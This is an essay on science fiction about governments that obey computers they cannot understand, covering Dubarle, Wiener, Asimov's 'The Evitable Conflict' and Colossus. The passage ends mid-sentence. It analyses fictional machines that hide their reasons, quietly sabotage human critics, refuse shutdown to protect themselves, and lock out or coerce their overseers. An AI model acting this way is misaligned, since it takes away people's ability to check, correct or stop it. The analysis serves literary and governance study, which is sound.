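# Fictional governments that obey a computer they do not understand

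## What these stories are and where they came from

In science fiction, a governing machine is a computer whose outputs settle public decisions, whether or not it has legal authority to rule. Writers have imagined such machines since at least 1909, and far more often since the late 1940s, when newspapers began covering the first electronic computers. Most of these stories still have a human government, where ministers hold meetings, police officers make arrests, and technicians enter the data. These officials, meaning anyone who acts for an institution on the machine's output, take their decisions from the computer and could not explain them.

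Three conditions mark the arrangement:

1. People in the story believe that the machine knows more than any human about the matter it decides.
2. Officials act on its output because the machine gave it, without judging the reasons for themselves. This is deference.
3. Those officials cannot find out how the machine reached the output. This is opacity.

Officials will go on obeying a machine as long as they think it knows best, even if it is broken or working from false data. In the stories that matter here, they also cannot understand how the machine works. A minister who could read the machine's workings but never bothers to does not fit this description, nor does an engineer who refuses to act on a calculation because she cannot follow it.

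Robot revolts and stories about computers used as tools fall outside this category. In a robot revolt, the machine takes power by force, and nobody defers to it. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Computers* gives early examples in Edmond Hamilton's *The Metal Giants* (1926) and Miles J. Breuer's "Paradise and Iron" (1930), where artificial brains go mad and turn on their creators. Stories about governing machines often include a human rebellion, but that does not make them robot revolts. Arthur C. Clarke's "The Nine Billion Names of God" (1953) shows a computer used as a tool. Monks hire it to print every possible name of God, a job far too long to do by hand, but they supply the rule for making the names, and anyone could check a page against it. A tool can become a governing machine with no change to its hardware if officials obey its output without checking it.

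### Three ways of not understanding a machine

Officials can fail to understand a machine for different reasons. Jenna Burrell, who studies the social side of computing, identified three in *How the Machine 'Thinks'*, her 2016 paper on machine-learning algorithms. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) summarises her reasons as follows. A corporation or state may keep the system secret, to protect itself or to deceive. People may lack the specialist training needed to read code. Or the algorithm may work differently from human reasoning, because it optimises over a huge number of dimensions at once and none of its steps has a meaning that a person would recognise.

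Suppose a computer orders a minister to close a steelworks, and the minister does not know why. If the reasons are secret, they are in a file that someone can open. If the minister lacks training, a programmer could explain the reasons from a printout. If the reasons are too complex for any human to grasp, nobody could explain the order even if the minister published the printout and hired every programmer in the country.

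According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), Burrell distinguished forms of opacity because they need different remedies. A court order might open a secret file, but it can't make an incomprehensible calculation understandable. *The What, the Why, and the How* argues that machines able to explain themselves could reduce the opacity caused by lack of training and by complexity, but that secrecy is harder to remedy and sometimes nobody wants to remedy it. This hope for explanations seems too optimistic for a governing machine, because each explanation is another output that officials must take on trust if they can't test it independently.

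Missing training and sheer complexity are hard to separate in practice. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) argues that opacity depends on the user as well as the system, since a competent person may understand a machine in principle but be unable to follow its many connections. A post on the academic blog Crooked Timber (2026), paraphrasing the philosopher Paul Humphreys, describes a system as opaque when the person responsible cannot survey the steps from input to output soon enough. By this definition, a machine that ten experts could untangle in ten years is opaque to a minister who has to answer by Friday. The post adds that human minds are often opaque to each other in the same sense, so opacity alone does not distinguish a governing machine from a trusted human adviser.

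*Deep opacity and AI* (2025) divides the subject differently, into "shallow" opacity, which comes from power structures; "standard" opacity, which comes from the method of processing; and "deep" opacity, which concerns the informational content itself. Burrell's scheme suits fiction better because it depends on who, if anyone, could explain the order, and a plot usually answers that sooner or later.

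### Dubarle's article in *Le Monde*

Stories about machines that produce learned work for people who do not understand it are older than computers. Franklin's *Computers in Fiction* (2000) begins its history with the Engine in Jonathan Swift's *Gulliver's Travels* (1726), which was supposed to let "the most ignorant Person" write books on politics and law, among other subjects. Swift was making fun of inventors, and no one in the book uses the Engine to govern.

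The idea of a governing machine entered public debate on 28 December 1948, when *Le Monde* printed an article by Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar and theologian with a strong interest in logic. Its headline included the phrase "machine à gouverner" (machine for governing). Dubarle was reviewing *Cybernetics*, a book on control and communication in animals and machines that the American mathematician Norbert Wiener had published two months earlier. Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Règne machinal* (2021), a French polemic against computerised administration, reprints the whole article.

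Dubarle started from machines that existed or seemed close. The new American calculators could work out the path of an artillery shell in thirty seconds, which took a skilled human at least two days. Gun crews already used devices that predicted where an aircraft would be. He thought that a machine could soon run a postal-cheque office, or play chess without ever missing a checkmate in three moves. All of these machines gather data, work methodically through a set problem, reach a solution and, if necessary, carry it out.

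Dubarle asked why that should not be applied to a whole society. A machine would collect information on, for example, production and markets, combine it with the average psychology of the population and the measures open to the government at that moment, and compute how things would most probably develop. (Wiener's English version replaces the government's measures with "quantities which it is possible to measure", which leaves the government's own policy out of the calculation.) Dubarle admitted that human affairs yield only probabilities, but the anti-aircraft predictor already worked with probabilities, and its target was a pilot who knew that someone was shooting at him. The chess machine showed that a machine could, within limits, choose the best decision. Dubarle argued that government resembles a game in the mathematician John von Neumann's sense, though one with many players and incomplete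 rules.

The machine's forecasts alone would be enough to give a state political control, without violence. The state would be the best-informed player in every area and the only one co-ordinating everyone's partial decisions. Everyone else would have to choose between almost immediate ruin and co-operation with the plan. A grain merchant who bet against the plan, for example, would face an opponent with better forecasts and influence over every other market.

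Dubarle did not expect any of this soon. The volume of data was one obstacle, but a worse one was that the predictions would be unstable, because people react to each result and this changes the rules of the game. His example was the Gallup poll, which had just failed to foresee Harry Truman's re-election. As far as he could judge, only two conditions could make the forecasts stable. One was that most players remain unaware enough for informed players to exploit them, and the informed players might even organise a way to paralyse public awareness. The other was that people have enough goodwill to leave their decisions to one or a few privileged leaders.

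That pair closely resembles opacity and deference, and it is the most original idea in the article. People might be expected to obey a machine because it is accurate, but Dubarle argues that the machine can also be accurate only if people obey it or do not notice what it is doing. He feared a world state that would secure the "statistical happiness of the masses" through deliberate injustice, and he suggested that the cybernetics teams add some anthropologists and perhaps a philosopher.

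In his version, the informed players who profit from the machine apparently know what they are doing, and only the public does not understand what is happening. In the later science fiction, the officials do not understand it either.

### Wiener's answer

Some early writers on computers were optimistic. Edmund Berkeley's popular book *Giant brains; or, Machines that think* (1949) promised that machines would relieve people of mental labour as much as printing had relieved them of writing. Wiener shared Dubarle's unease. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), he quoted Dubarle's article at length and called it "very penetrating", but he saw the danger elsewhere.

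He feared that one person or a group would use such machines, "helpless by themselves", to tighten their control over everyone else. The machine itself did not frighten him because, as he writes in the revised edition of 1954, it is far too crude to show a thousandth part of the independent, purposive behaviour of a human being. He also feared that political leaders might govern without machines, by techniques as indifferent to human possibility as if someone had conceived them mechanically. He thought a sort of governing machine was already running on both sides of the Cold War, in the form of game theory used by a "machine-like group of men". His disagreement with Dubarle is smaller than it looks, since Dubarle's skilled players are people too.

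A few pages later, Wiener describes a different danger that involves no villain. He says that modern people, especially Americans, have plenty of "know-how" but little "know-what", the ability to decide what their purposes should be. They will therefore accept the machine's decisions "without too much inquiry as to the motives and principles behind these". He uses two old tales to show what may follow. A machine that cannot learn follows instructions completely literally, like the monkey's paw in W. W. Jacobs's story. A father wishes on the paw for a hundred pounds and receives it as compensation for his son's death. Wiener compares a machine that can learn to the djinn in the bottle, because nothing obliges it to decide as its owners would have.

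Wiener's rule is that people should not let a machine decide their conduct unless they have first examined the laws of its action and know that they can accept its principles. He is asking for an audit, a check of the machine's reasoning, data or aims by someone who can detect a fault and act on it. An audit can reveal what has been kept secret, and experts can carry it out when other people lack the training. Wiener does not say what people should do about a useful machine that even experts cannot understand.

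By 1960, Wiener's own work showed a problem with locating the danger in the people who use the machine, which is that they may not understand it. The summary line of his *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* warns that learning machines may develop unforeseen strategies "at rates that baffle their programmers". If even the programmers do not understand a machine, the good intentions of its users are no protection.

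### Fiction and the French computer

Mathieu Triclot (2010), in *La machine à gouverner*, argues that the dark political fantasy in Dubarle's article helped to define what a computer was in France. In December 1948 hardly any machine that deserved to be called a computer existed anywhere, and certainly none in France, so readers had no example to look at. Dubarle pictured the new devices fully developed, as a machine that runs a state, which gave readers a way to grasp that these were more than fast calculators and that they processed information in general. Without its nightmarish element, Triclot argues, the fantasy contains one of the main French definitions of the computer, perhaps the main one, as a device for the rational management of organisations.

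Triclot supports this with the machines of Louis Couffignal, who directed a state computing laboratory in Paris from 1946. Couffignal toured the American projects and concluded that their approach was wrong. He wanted a machine that copied an office of human calculators, with several stages of the work running at once, and he called its design a problem in the scientific organisation of labour. It had no large memory or stored program and could not choose its next step according to a result, so by Triclot's standard it was not a computer. The programme failed and ended in 1952.

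The engineer Couffignal had set out his ideas in a magazine article of February 1948, ten months before the friar Dubarle wrote, and Triclot thinks Dubarle borrowed some of his examples from it. The traceable influence therefore runs from Couffignal to Dubarle. Both men later belonged to the same cybernetics society, founded in 1950, and Dubarle went on to sit on a terminology committee for operational research, the mathematics of planning and logistics. These links and the parallel between the two men's ideas are good evidence that they shared a picture of what computers were for, but they don't show that anyone built a machine differently because of what Dubarle wrote.

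Dubarle soon dropped the idea. In September 1950 the review *Esprit* devoted an issue to cybernetics, and its editor, Albert Béguin, took up the theme of an inhuman city ruled by calculation. In the same issue, Dubarle wrote that the means for a scientifically effective government barely existed and that there was time to think about it.

### The main works

Science fiction had its own tradition of such stories. John W. Campbell wrote about a benevolent ruling machine thirteen years before Dubarle did, and by the time *Esprit* appeared Isaac Asimov had already published a story in which computers manage the world economy. Science fiction writers were never uniformly hostile to machine rule. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction calls revolutions against a more or less benign mechanical ruler commonplace in the genre, and describes Asimov as consistently favourable to a society run by machines.

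It also notes that writers kept imagining advanced computers as machines the size of buildings, cities or even planets, and mostly failed to foresee the microprocessor. This affected the politics of the stories, because a computer that fills a building needs someone to guard the door and carry the questions in. Most of the works below date from those decades, and the Encyclopedia is the source for most of the twentieth-century dates.

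- **1909:** E. M. Forster, "The Machine Stops". An underground civilisation lives by a Machine that no one any longer understands as a whole.
- **1935:** John W. Campbell, writing as Don A. Stuart, "The Machine". A benevolent machine leaves humanity, to save people from stagnating in dependence on it.
- **1945:** A. E. van Vogt, *The World of Null-A*. A Games Machine tests candidates and allots public posts.
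- **1950:** Isaac Asimov, "The Evitable Conflict". Four Machines direct the world economy.
- **1951:** Francis G. Rayer, *Tomorrow Sometimes Comes*. People revolt against a mechanical mind that rules them.
- **1955:** Asimov, "Franchise". The computer Multivac questions a single voter and works out the result of a national election.
- **1958:** Asimov, "All the Troubles of the World". Multivac forecasts crimes, and officials act before anyone commits them.
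- **1960:** Philip K. Dick, *Vulcan's Hammer*. A world government takes its policy from the computer Vulcan 3.
- **1961:** Asimov, "The Machine That Won the War". After a victory, the men who served a war computer compare notes.
- **1966:** D. F. Jones, *Colossus*. A president gives a sealed computer control of his country's nuclear missiles.
- **1966:** Olof Johannesson, a pen name of the physicist Hannes Alfvén, *The Tale of the Big Computer*. A history from the future treats computers as the goal of evolution.
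- **1966:** Lloyd Biggle Jr., *Watchers of the Dark*. Supreme, a computer as large as a planet, governs the galaxy.
- **1970:** Ira Levin, *This Perfect Day*. One computer assigns everybody's work, marriage and medical treatment.
- **1970:** D. G. Compton, *The Steel Crocodile*. A technocratic elite uses a computer repressively, with good intentions.
- **1975:** Asimov, "The Life and Times of Multivac". A satire asks whether rebellion against a ruling computer is desirable or necessary.
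- **1976:** Frederik Pohl, *Man Plus*. Computers take over in secret, possibly for the best.
- **2011:** *Person of Interest*, American television series. A surveillance computer hands government agents the identities of suspects without saying why.
- **2012:** *Psycho-Pass*, Japanese animated series. Police weapons fire only when the Sibyl System's reading of the target allows it.
- **2016:** Neal Shusterman, *Scythe*. An artificial intelligence called the Thunderhead administers almost everything on Earth except the taking of life.
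- **2020:** *Westworld*, third season, American television series. A company's computer, Rehoboam, steers careers and lives by prediction.

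## Asimov's Machines: an economy run by computers no one can check

"The Evitable Conflict" appeared in the magazine *Astounding Science Fiction* in June 1950, and later that year Asimov made it the last of the linked stories in *I, Robot*. It is set in 2052, when four enormous computers called the Machines direct the economy of a united Earth. Each Machine serves one Region, and each Region has a Vice-Co-ordinator who answers to the World Co-ordinator, Stephen Byerley. Asimov had very little real computing to draw on. According to Deseret News' *Isaac Asimov on AI and robots* (2026), the first robot to seek out its own recharging came only two years before the story appeared, and the first program that could play checkers against a person was still a year away.

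The Machines cannot force anyone to do anything, so the whole planet's economy depends on people deferring to them. Byerley explains that a factory's owner can run it only as the Machines direct, because that is the wisest course and people know it.

Lately there have been small mistakes in the economy. World Steel has produced 20,000 long tons too much, which the world would use up within days. The Mexican Canal is two months late, the mercury mines at Almaden have fallen short since the spring, and a hydroponics works at Tientsin is laying men off. They worry Byerley because he credits the Machines with ending war. In his view, each age had a conflict that apparently only force could settle, over dynasties, then religion, then colonies, then economic systems, and force never settled any of them. The Machines ended the last of these by making it pointless to fight over who owns the factories.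 If they are failing, he expects the wars to come back.

He takes the problem to Susan Calvin, a robopsychologist at U. S. Robots and Mechanical Men. Her job is to explain robots' behavior using the laws built into their brains.

The story is one fireside conversation containing four interviews, and its reputation rests on its idea. The Polish novelist Stanisław Lem (1970), in *Фантастика и футурология*, the Russian edition of his study of science fiction and futurology, reportedly praised its central theme as valuable both for futurology and empirically. Lem explains in his preface that he searched science fiction for traces of prediction, after reading some 62,000 pages of it in books alone. He wanted to judge imagination by the laws of imagination and forecasts by the methods of forecasting, and a rather dull story can still do well as a forecast.

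### Ten steps away from the mathematicians

Byerley first asks Vincent Silver, the company's director of research, to have his staff check the Machines. Silver replies that no human could. A team of mathematicians had spent several years calculating the design of one positronic brain (Asimov's term for a robot's brain) that could do similar calculations itself. They used it to design a more complicated brain, used that one to design another, and so on. The Machines are the result of ten such steps.

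People take part in every step, but after the first they mostly rely on the previous brain's work. The mathematicians could have checked the first design by hand. Presumably nobody decided to stop checking, because each later step would have looked like a modest extension of a method that had just worked.

The risk of an unnoticed flaw still grows with each step. If each step had, for illustration, a 1 per cent chance of introducing one, the chance of at least one in ten steps would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or nearly 10 per cent. A cleverer brain might catch the mistakes of the one before it, but no human could confirm that it had.

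Burrell distinguished three kinds of opacity, and this is the kind that comes from complexity. Silver is not hiding anything, and more training would not help him. Calvin remarks that Silver's two predecessors, both dead, never had such problems, and that perhaps roboticists as a whole should now die, since they no longer understand what they make.

Silver is nevertheless certain that the Machines contain no errors. He says that they correct themselves and that a fault in their relays would violate the fundamental laws of nature. But he can't inspect the self-correction any more than he can inspect the rest. His guarantee also covers less than Byerley needs, because at best it rules out errors in calculation, and a Machine could calculate perfectly while pursuing something nobody asked for.

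The four Machines can't check one another, because the data each one uses include the assumption that the other three are right. Calvin points out that if one goes wrong, the other three will too. Four imperfect results could therefore come from a single fault, and agreement among the Machines would be poor evidence that any of them was correct.

In strict secrecy, Byerley and Silver then give the Machine the original data on steel, its own answer and a record of what happened, and ask it to explain the discrepancy. It replies, "The matter admits of no explanation."

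Silver thinks that either the Machine had too little data, which he admits is unlikely, or it could not acknowledge giving an answer that implied harm to a human being, because its basic law forbids such harm. Calvin later points out that the Machine did not say that no explanation existed or that it could not find one, and she concludes that it has an explanation but refuses to give it.

Calvin's reading of the sentence is strained. In ordinary English, a matter that "admits of no explanation" is one that nobody can explain. The phrase describes the matter and leaves open what the Machine knows or is willing to tell. Calvin treats "admits" as though the Machine were doing the admitting. She could still be right, since a Machine with something to hide might well choose an ambiguous sentence, but the wording is weak evidence for her reading.

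If her reading is right, Byerley can't understand the Machine's decisions partly because they are complex and partly because the Machine is keeping its reasons secret. A court order could not reveal those reasons, because nobody can read the Machine's brain.

### The four Vice-Co-ordinators

Byerley can't check the Machines, so he turns to their data. He reasons that if the Machines are never wrong, someone must be giving them false information. He tours the four Regions and questions the officials who run each one.

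Ching Hso-lin is responsible for the Eastern Region, which has 1.7 billion people, about half of humanity. He knows the yeast industry well enough to lecture Byerley on the two thousand strains that feed the East, and on which of them need biotin or seventeen different amino acids. But he leaves decisions about the industry to the Machine, and he calls his job largely a sinecure because the Machine does all the work.

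Ching defends the Machine's record by saying that waste in the past year came to less than 0.1 per cent of turnover. Byerley answers that it was nearer 0.001 per cent in the Machine's first years, so waste may have grown up to a hundredfold as a share of the Region's output. Ching dismisses this, saying that the yeast industry has grown twentyfold in a decade and that imperfections increase with complications.

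Growth alone can't explain the change, because both figures are percentages. An industry that grew twentyfold and stayed equally efficient would still waste 0.001 per cent. The added complexity could be the cause, but Ching has no estimate of how much waste it should produce, so he could give the same explanation for 1 per cent or 5.

One case does puzzle Ching. Rama Vrasayana ran a plant that extracted iodine from brine, and he went bankrupt after a rival with a better process opened in the same city. Preventing harmful competition is one of the Machine's main functions. Ching is surprised that it never warned Vrasayana to modernise or merge, though not that it allowed the new plant. He does not ask why, and he tells Byerley he has no other complaints.

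Lincoln Ngoma, of the Tropic Region, calls the Machine a convenient labour-saving device that his people could do without if they had to, but he also says that they feed it data, take its results and follow its instructions.

He is responsible for the Mexican Canal, which fell behind schedule after a cave-in that he blames on the chief engineer, Francisco Villafranca. When the Machine processed Villafranca's data again, it gave different answers from the ones he had used, which had not accounted for heavy rain. Villafranca insisted that the Machine had given him a different answer the first time and that he had followed it faithfully. He quit when he was offered a lower post.

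Villafranca's claim was easy to check, because anyone could compare a copy of the Machine's first answer with the second without understanding the Machine. But Ngoma can't find the papers on the case, and complains that his filing system is no good. As far as he can say, the only test of the accusation was to consult the same Machine.

Madame Szegeczowska, of the European Region, is resigned to Europe being an economic appendage of the North. She says the Machine can only tell Europe "Do this and it will be best for you", and she believes this role is what is best. She compares it to the four centuries of peace that Greece enjoyed under Rome, which she calls a sort of death, but a restful one. She suspects that the Northern company in charge of the Almaden mines never consulted the Machine. The directors say they did, and she admits she has no evidence against them. The company is now selling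 out to local Spaniards, who she thinks will follow the Machine more reliably.

Hiram Mackenzie, of the Northern Region, is the only one of the four Co-ordinators with technical training, which he thinks they should all have. He assures Byerley that false data can't get through. People and mechanical devices screen everything first, then the Machine compares each new fact with all its others and rejects any that don't fit. If someone told it that the average July temperature in Iowa was 57 degrees Fahrenheit, it would give no answer. To get false data past it, someone would have to invent a consistent set of falsehoods, either too subtle for it to detect or outside its experience.

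This is the best argument any of the four offers, but it has two weaknesses. A consistency test rejects unprecedented data as well as false data, so if Iowa really did have a July that cold, the Machine would reject the true figure. The screening also guards only against people giving the Machine bad data, so it does nothing to protect them if the Machine itself causes harm.

Mackenzie also warns Byerley that the Machine doesn't know everything. Expert buyers grade raw cotton by pulling out a tuft, feeling it and listening to it crackle. They can't explain how they do it, so there is no data to give the Machine, and it can't replace them. The buyers' judgment is as opaque as the Machines', but spinning the cotton soon shows if a buyer has graded it wrongly. No comparable test exists for a plan covering half the Earth, because nobody but the Machines can work out what the best plan would have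 been.

The four officials' opinions of the Machine range from Ngoma's condescension to Madame Szegeczowska's fatalism, but all four follow it. They also all blame the trouble on something other than the Machine. Ching blames complexity, Ngoma an engineer, Madame Szegeczowska a foreign company, and Mackenzie a shortage of people who ask the right questions. Byerley complains to Calvin that they all minimise the trouble.

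### Allowing for disobedience

The remaining possibility is that the data and the answers are right, but people are ignoring the answers. Byerley suspects the Society for Humanity, a small group of powerful men, most of them in the North, who hate being what they call "the Machine's office-boy". Its members include five directors of World Steel, Villafranca, Vrasayana and at least one man connected with the company at Almaden. Byerley thinks they are disobeying the Machines on purpose, accepting losses now to destroy public faith in the Machines. He plans to outlaw the Society, remove its members from every responsible post and make all future executives swear that they don't belong. He concedes that this will mean a certain loss of civil liberties.

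Calvin tells him he is mistaken, because nobody can disobey the Machines in any way that matters. Whenever an executive departs from their instructions, the departure becomes part of the data for the next problem. The Machine learns how far and in what direction he tends to disobey, then biases its next answer just enough that his disobedience produces the intended result.

Asimov gives no formula for how the Machines correct for disobedience, so this one is only an illustration. Let Q be the best amount of steel to produce, and suppose an executive always leaves out a fraction d of whatever the Machine orders. Ordering Q would yield only Q × (1 − d), so the Machine orders Q / (1 − d). If Q = 100 and d = 0.2, it orders 125. The executive makes a fifth less, believing he has defied the Machine, and produces the 100 it intended.

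The method depends on knowing d in advance. The order of 125 is right only for someone who holds back 20 per cent:

| Share that the executive really leaves out | Result of an order for 125 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 125 |
| 10% | 112.5 |
| 20% | 100 |
| 40% | 75 |

Now suppose that he obeys fully half the time and leaves out 40 per cent the other half, with no pattern the Machine can detect. He still leaves out 20 per cent on average, so the Machine still orders 125. It gets either 125 or 75, which average 100, but every result misses the target by 25. No single order would produce 100 both when he obeys fully and when he leaves out 40 per cent.

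A Machine that runs a large economy is partly protected from this. If a hundred steelworks each had an executive like that, and they acted independently, their errors would mostly cancel out, and total output would usually come within about 5 per cent of the target. That may be good enough for steel, but the Mexican Canal is a single project with one chief engineer, so there are no other engineers' errors to offset that engineer's. The protection also fails if the executives act together, which members of the Society could arrange at their annual conference in New York.

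There are simpler ways to defeat the correction. A larger order has no effect on an executive who makes 80 tons regardless. The Machine also can't scale up an instruction to open or close a plant. An executive who works out that his orders include a margin for his disobedience can adjust for the margin, and the Machine must then adjust for his adjustment.

Dubarle had foreseen this last difficulty, and one of his two remedies was to keep most people unaware. By that reasoning, the Machine has a practical motive for giving no explanations, because its corrections work best on executives who don't know about them. Calvin never mentions this motive and gives the Machine a kinder one.

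### The widened First Law

If the Machines can correct for disobedience, disobedience can't have caused the errors. Calvin concludes that the Machines made them deliberately.

Her argument starts from the Three Laws of Robotics, which Asimov introduced in his earlier story "Runaround". Roger Clarke, who writes on information technology, gives their original wording. Under the First Law, a robot may not injure "a human being" or allow one to come to harm through inaction. The Second requires a robot to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third requires it to protect its own existence unless this conflicts with either of the others.

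Calvin then reasons as follows:

1. The Machines work for all of humanity and not for any one person, so the First Law, as it applies to them, forbids a Machine to harm humanity or to stand by while humanity is harmed.
2. What harms humanity most is economic dislocation.
3. The likeliest cause of future dislocation is the destruction of the Machines.
4. The Machines must therefore preserve themselves for humanity's sake, and get rid of the people who threaten them while doing as little harm as possible.

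The Machine lets Vrasayana lose his factory, and he finds another job where he can do no damage. Villafranca no longer runs an important project. The company at Almaden gives up the mines, and the directors of World Steel are losing their grip on the industry. Calvin says the Machine is rocking the boat just enough to shake off a few people clinging to the side.

The first step in Calvin's argument is the weakest. No engineer in the story rewrites the First Law. Calvin infers the new version from the Machines' job, but a robot that works for an entire factory does not thereby gain permission to injure one of the workers. Byerley unknowingly makes the same leap early in the conversation, before Calvin has proposed anything, when he says that the First Law gives the Machines the good of humanity at heart, although the original law does not mention humanity.

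The original law protects each person separately, so a robot could not ruin Vrasayana for the benefit of everyone else. The new law allows this if the harm prevents a greater one and the Machine judges it to be minimal.

Widening the First Law also reorders the other two. In the original scheme, a robot's own survival ranks below obedience, so a robot must destroy itself if a human orders it to. Once humanity needs the Machines, the First Law requires them to protect themselves, and this outranks obedience, so they must refuse an order to shut down. Asimov gets this result by changing who the First Law protects, without giving the Machines any ambition or dislike of people.

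It also becomes much harder to tell when a robot has broken the law. Anyone can see that a robot has struck a man, but judging whether a bankruptcy in the East has harmed humanity requires predicting how the world would have gone without it, which only the Machines can do. People therefore cannot check the safeguard that was supposed to make it reasonable to trust a computer they do not understand.

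In the 1950 story, the idea that the Machines protect humanity as a whole is only one character's theory to explain a steel surplus. In later novels, Asimov made protecting humanity a separate rule, the Zeroth Law, which ranks above the other three.

Calvin uses the same law to explain why the Machine tells people nothing. It must not make them unhappy, and they would be unhappy, and their pride would suffer, if they learned that the Machines were directing their future. She makes the same argument in "Evidence", the preceding story. There she says that a robot would make the best possible ruler, and that after a decent term it would leave office without revealing what it was, because the knowledge would hurt people. She says this to Byerley, who she believes is such a robot. If she is right, even a robot can't understand the Machines, and her explanation of them horrifies him as much as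 it would anyone.

Susan Calvin thinks this may be wonderful. In her view, the Machines might be leading humanity towards farming villages, complete urbanisation, a caste system or anarchy, and whichever it is will be for the best. She says that all conflicts are now "evitable", meaning avoidable, and that only the Machines are inevitable.

### How good is Calvin's guess?

Byerley objects that Calvin is guessing. She agrees, but tells him he had better rely on a guess based on a lifetime's experience with robots. Earlier that evening, she had told him that this experience was of almost no use here. She said the Machines were so specialised that they had no personality, which left little room for the interplay of laws she knew how to interpret, and she doubted that she could help him at all. Between the two statements she learns nothing new about how the Machines work, and hears only about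 the interviews and who belongs to the Society.

The evidence for a pattern is weaker than Byerley or Calvin notices. Byerley begins with four problems: the steel, the canal, the mercury and the layoffs at Tientsin. By the end, his list of four cases involving the Society has Vrasayana's iodine plant in place of Tientsin. Nobody connects Tientsin's idle yeast vats with any member of the Society, and the men who lost their jobs there were ordinary workers. Calvin also doesn't discuss the long rise in waste in the East, which seems far too large to be the result of a campaign against a handful of managers.

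Byerley also never counts how many Society members did well in the same months, or how many of the troubles involved no member. He would need both numbers to test the pattern, because the Society recruits heads of factories and directors of industries, so some of its members would turn up in any list of industrial troubles. Early on, he mentions more problems of the same sort, but he never says who was responsible for them.

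Even if the pattern is real, a more ordinary explanation fits most of it. Suppose the Machine does bias its instructions to executives who tend to disobey. It would do this most to members of the Society, and if one of them then followed an instruction exactly, the result would be wrong. This would explain how Villafranca could have obeyed, as he claimed, and still had the cut cave in. It would also explain why the second run gave a different answer, since the Machine was no longer allowing for what Villafranca would do with it. On this account, failures would cluster among the Society's members without any plan to remove them. Calvin herself describes the mechanism but doesn't consider that it could misfire.

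Calvin makes one prediction that Byerley could test, which is that he will meet trouble at every turn if he tries to suppress the Society. His failure would only weakly support her theory, because a plan to ban a group of powerful industrialists and impose a loyalty oath on every executive in the world could easily fail without the Machines' interference. Success would be stronger evidence against it, but the story ends before he tries.

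The rest of her theory can't be tested in the same way. It treats correct steel output as a sign that the Machines are competent and any error as deliberate. She allows that they may be heading towards any kind of society, so even a collapse of industry could be part of the plan. An official who accepted this would have no reason to investigate errors, and a broken Machine would go undetected. Later stories also give general reasons why checks on such machines fail, but here the person best placed to carry out a check persuades the head of government not to pursue one.

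The Machines' silence is also hard to reconcile with Calvin's decision to talk. She says that making the explanation known would harm humanity, yet she gives it to a reporter for the Interplanetary Press, which has a potential audience of three billion people, and lets him quote her. It is the last of the stories she tells him, which make up *I, Robot*. If her theory is true, she is about to do the damage that the Machines have been working to prevent, and they have made no apparent effort to stop her. A defender of the theory could reply that the public will hear only a guess, since the Machines have confirmed nothing. But Calvin doesn't call it a guess when she speaks to the reporter. She says that 2052 was when she "found out all the truth".

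Byerley asks Calvin how they can take a chance on her being right, and she answers that they must. He came to her because he could not check the Machines, but he has no way to check whether she is right either.

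## Handing over the decision and losing the means to take it back

Byerley could still tell the world to ignore the Machines, although the world's economy would probably collapse if people listened. Officials in other stories hand a decision to a machine just as freely, but then find they cannot take it back.

These governments come to depend on the machine and could no longer do its work if it stopped. This can happen when people lock themselves out of the controls while they still know how to use them, as in D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966) and its 1970 film version. It can also happen when people forget how the work is done, as in stories by E. M. Forster, Isaac Asimov and Hannes Alfvén.

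### A computer that nobody can touch

In Jones's novel, Colossus is a computer that responds automatically to a nuclear attack on the United States of North America. The president is eager to switch it on, but its designer, Charles Forbin, has misgivings, according to *The Colossus Trilogy*, EBSCO's reference entry on the novel and its sequels. In a speech quoted by Kirkus Reviews, the president announces that since eight o'clock that morning the defence of the free world "has been the responsibility of a machine". The plot is possible because, in another line quoted in the review, "no human being can touch Colossus", let alone turn it off.

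The film is set in the near future, and its computer is under the Rocky Mountains. HILOBROW's *KLAATU YOU (41)* (2020) describes the almost wordless opening, in which Forbin, alone, looks over the banks of computers and then leaves across a retractable bridge.

RetroZap's *Colossus* lists the advantages that the film's president describes on television: the machine has no emotions, has superior processing power, and can defend itself against attack. According to the novel's blurb, reprinted by Worlds Without End, a machine without emotions would decide more quickly and logically.

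Colossus is sealed because an official who could overrule it might do so out of fear, or because an enemy had bribed or blackmailed him. Sealing the machine also makes it a better threat, since an enemy can't hope that someone will lose his nerve before the missiles launch. But it also means that the government accepts in advance every decision Colossus will ever make about the missiles, whereas someone who follows a computer's advice can usually stop.

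A lock that keeps spies away from the computer's controls also keeps out its designer. Suppose that without a lock there is a 2 per cent chance that someone misuses the controls and starts a war, but people would always stop the machine in time if it went wrong. With a lock, nobody can misuse the controls or stop the machine. If the machine has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong and starting a war, the lock halves the risk of war. If the chance is 4 per cent, the lock doubles it. A government can guess the risk of misuse from its long experience of spies and nervous officers, but it has no comparable experience from which to guess the risk that Colossus goes wrong, because Colossus has never run before.

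### From a request to a threat

In the film, shortly after Forbin turns Colossus on, the computer detects Guardian, a Soviet counterpart that American planners knew nothing about. In the novel, according to its publisher, Hachette, the Soviet Union announces Guardian itself. The film gives officials a better reason to defer to Colossus, because it has just found something their intelligence services missed.

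Colossus then asks to communicate with Guardian. This worries Forbin in the novel, because the computer he built should not be able to ask for anything. It is also working more than a hundred times faster than his team expected. Both are good evidence that its builders do not understand it. Engineers would normally stop a machine at this point and inspect it, but the lock prevents them from doing so.

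According to TCM's *The Forbin Project*, both computers in the film insist on a link, and each government agrees after taking safeguards to protect its confidential material. The safeguards address the known danger from the other government, but not the possibility that the two machines will find a common purpose.

The machines begin with the multiplication table and reach calculus in less than an hour. In the dialogue quoted in Sci-fi Interfaces' *Design fiction in sci-fi*, the president asks what they are up to. Forbin says he doesn't know, but he is thrilled by a new statement about gravitation in the printout. A discovery in physics is weak evidence about whether a machine should control missiles, and it doesn't show what the machine will do with them.

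Sci-fi Interfaces complains that the film mostly asserts the computer's intelligence without showing it. Early on, the computer impresses Forbin's colleague Markham by switching to a backup when a satellite loses power, but this is simple automation. The criticism is fair, though the omission leaves the audience in much the same position as the president, who also has to rely on Forbin's word.

The two governments cut the link, and the machines fire missiles. The officials have no choice but to restore it, according to Young's plot summary on an art school's wiki. The machines then shoot down a missile aimed at an American base, but Colossus's missile hits a Soviet oil refinery.

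Deference ends when the officials restore the link. Until then, they have gone along with Colossus because they thought that it knew more than they did, or because they saw no great harm in what it wanted. Now they obey because it will kill people if they don't, which is coercion. Two questions separate the cases:

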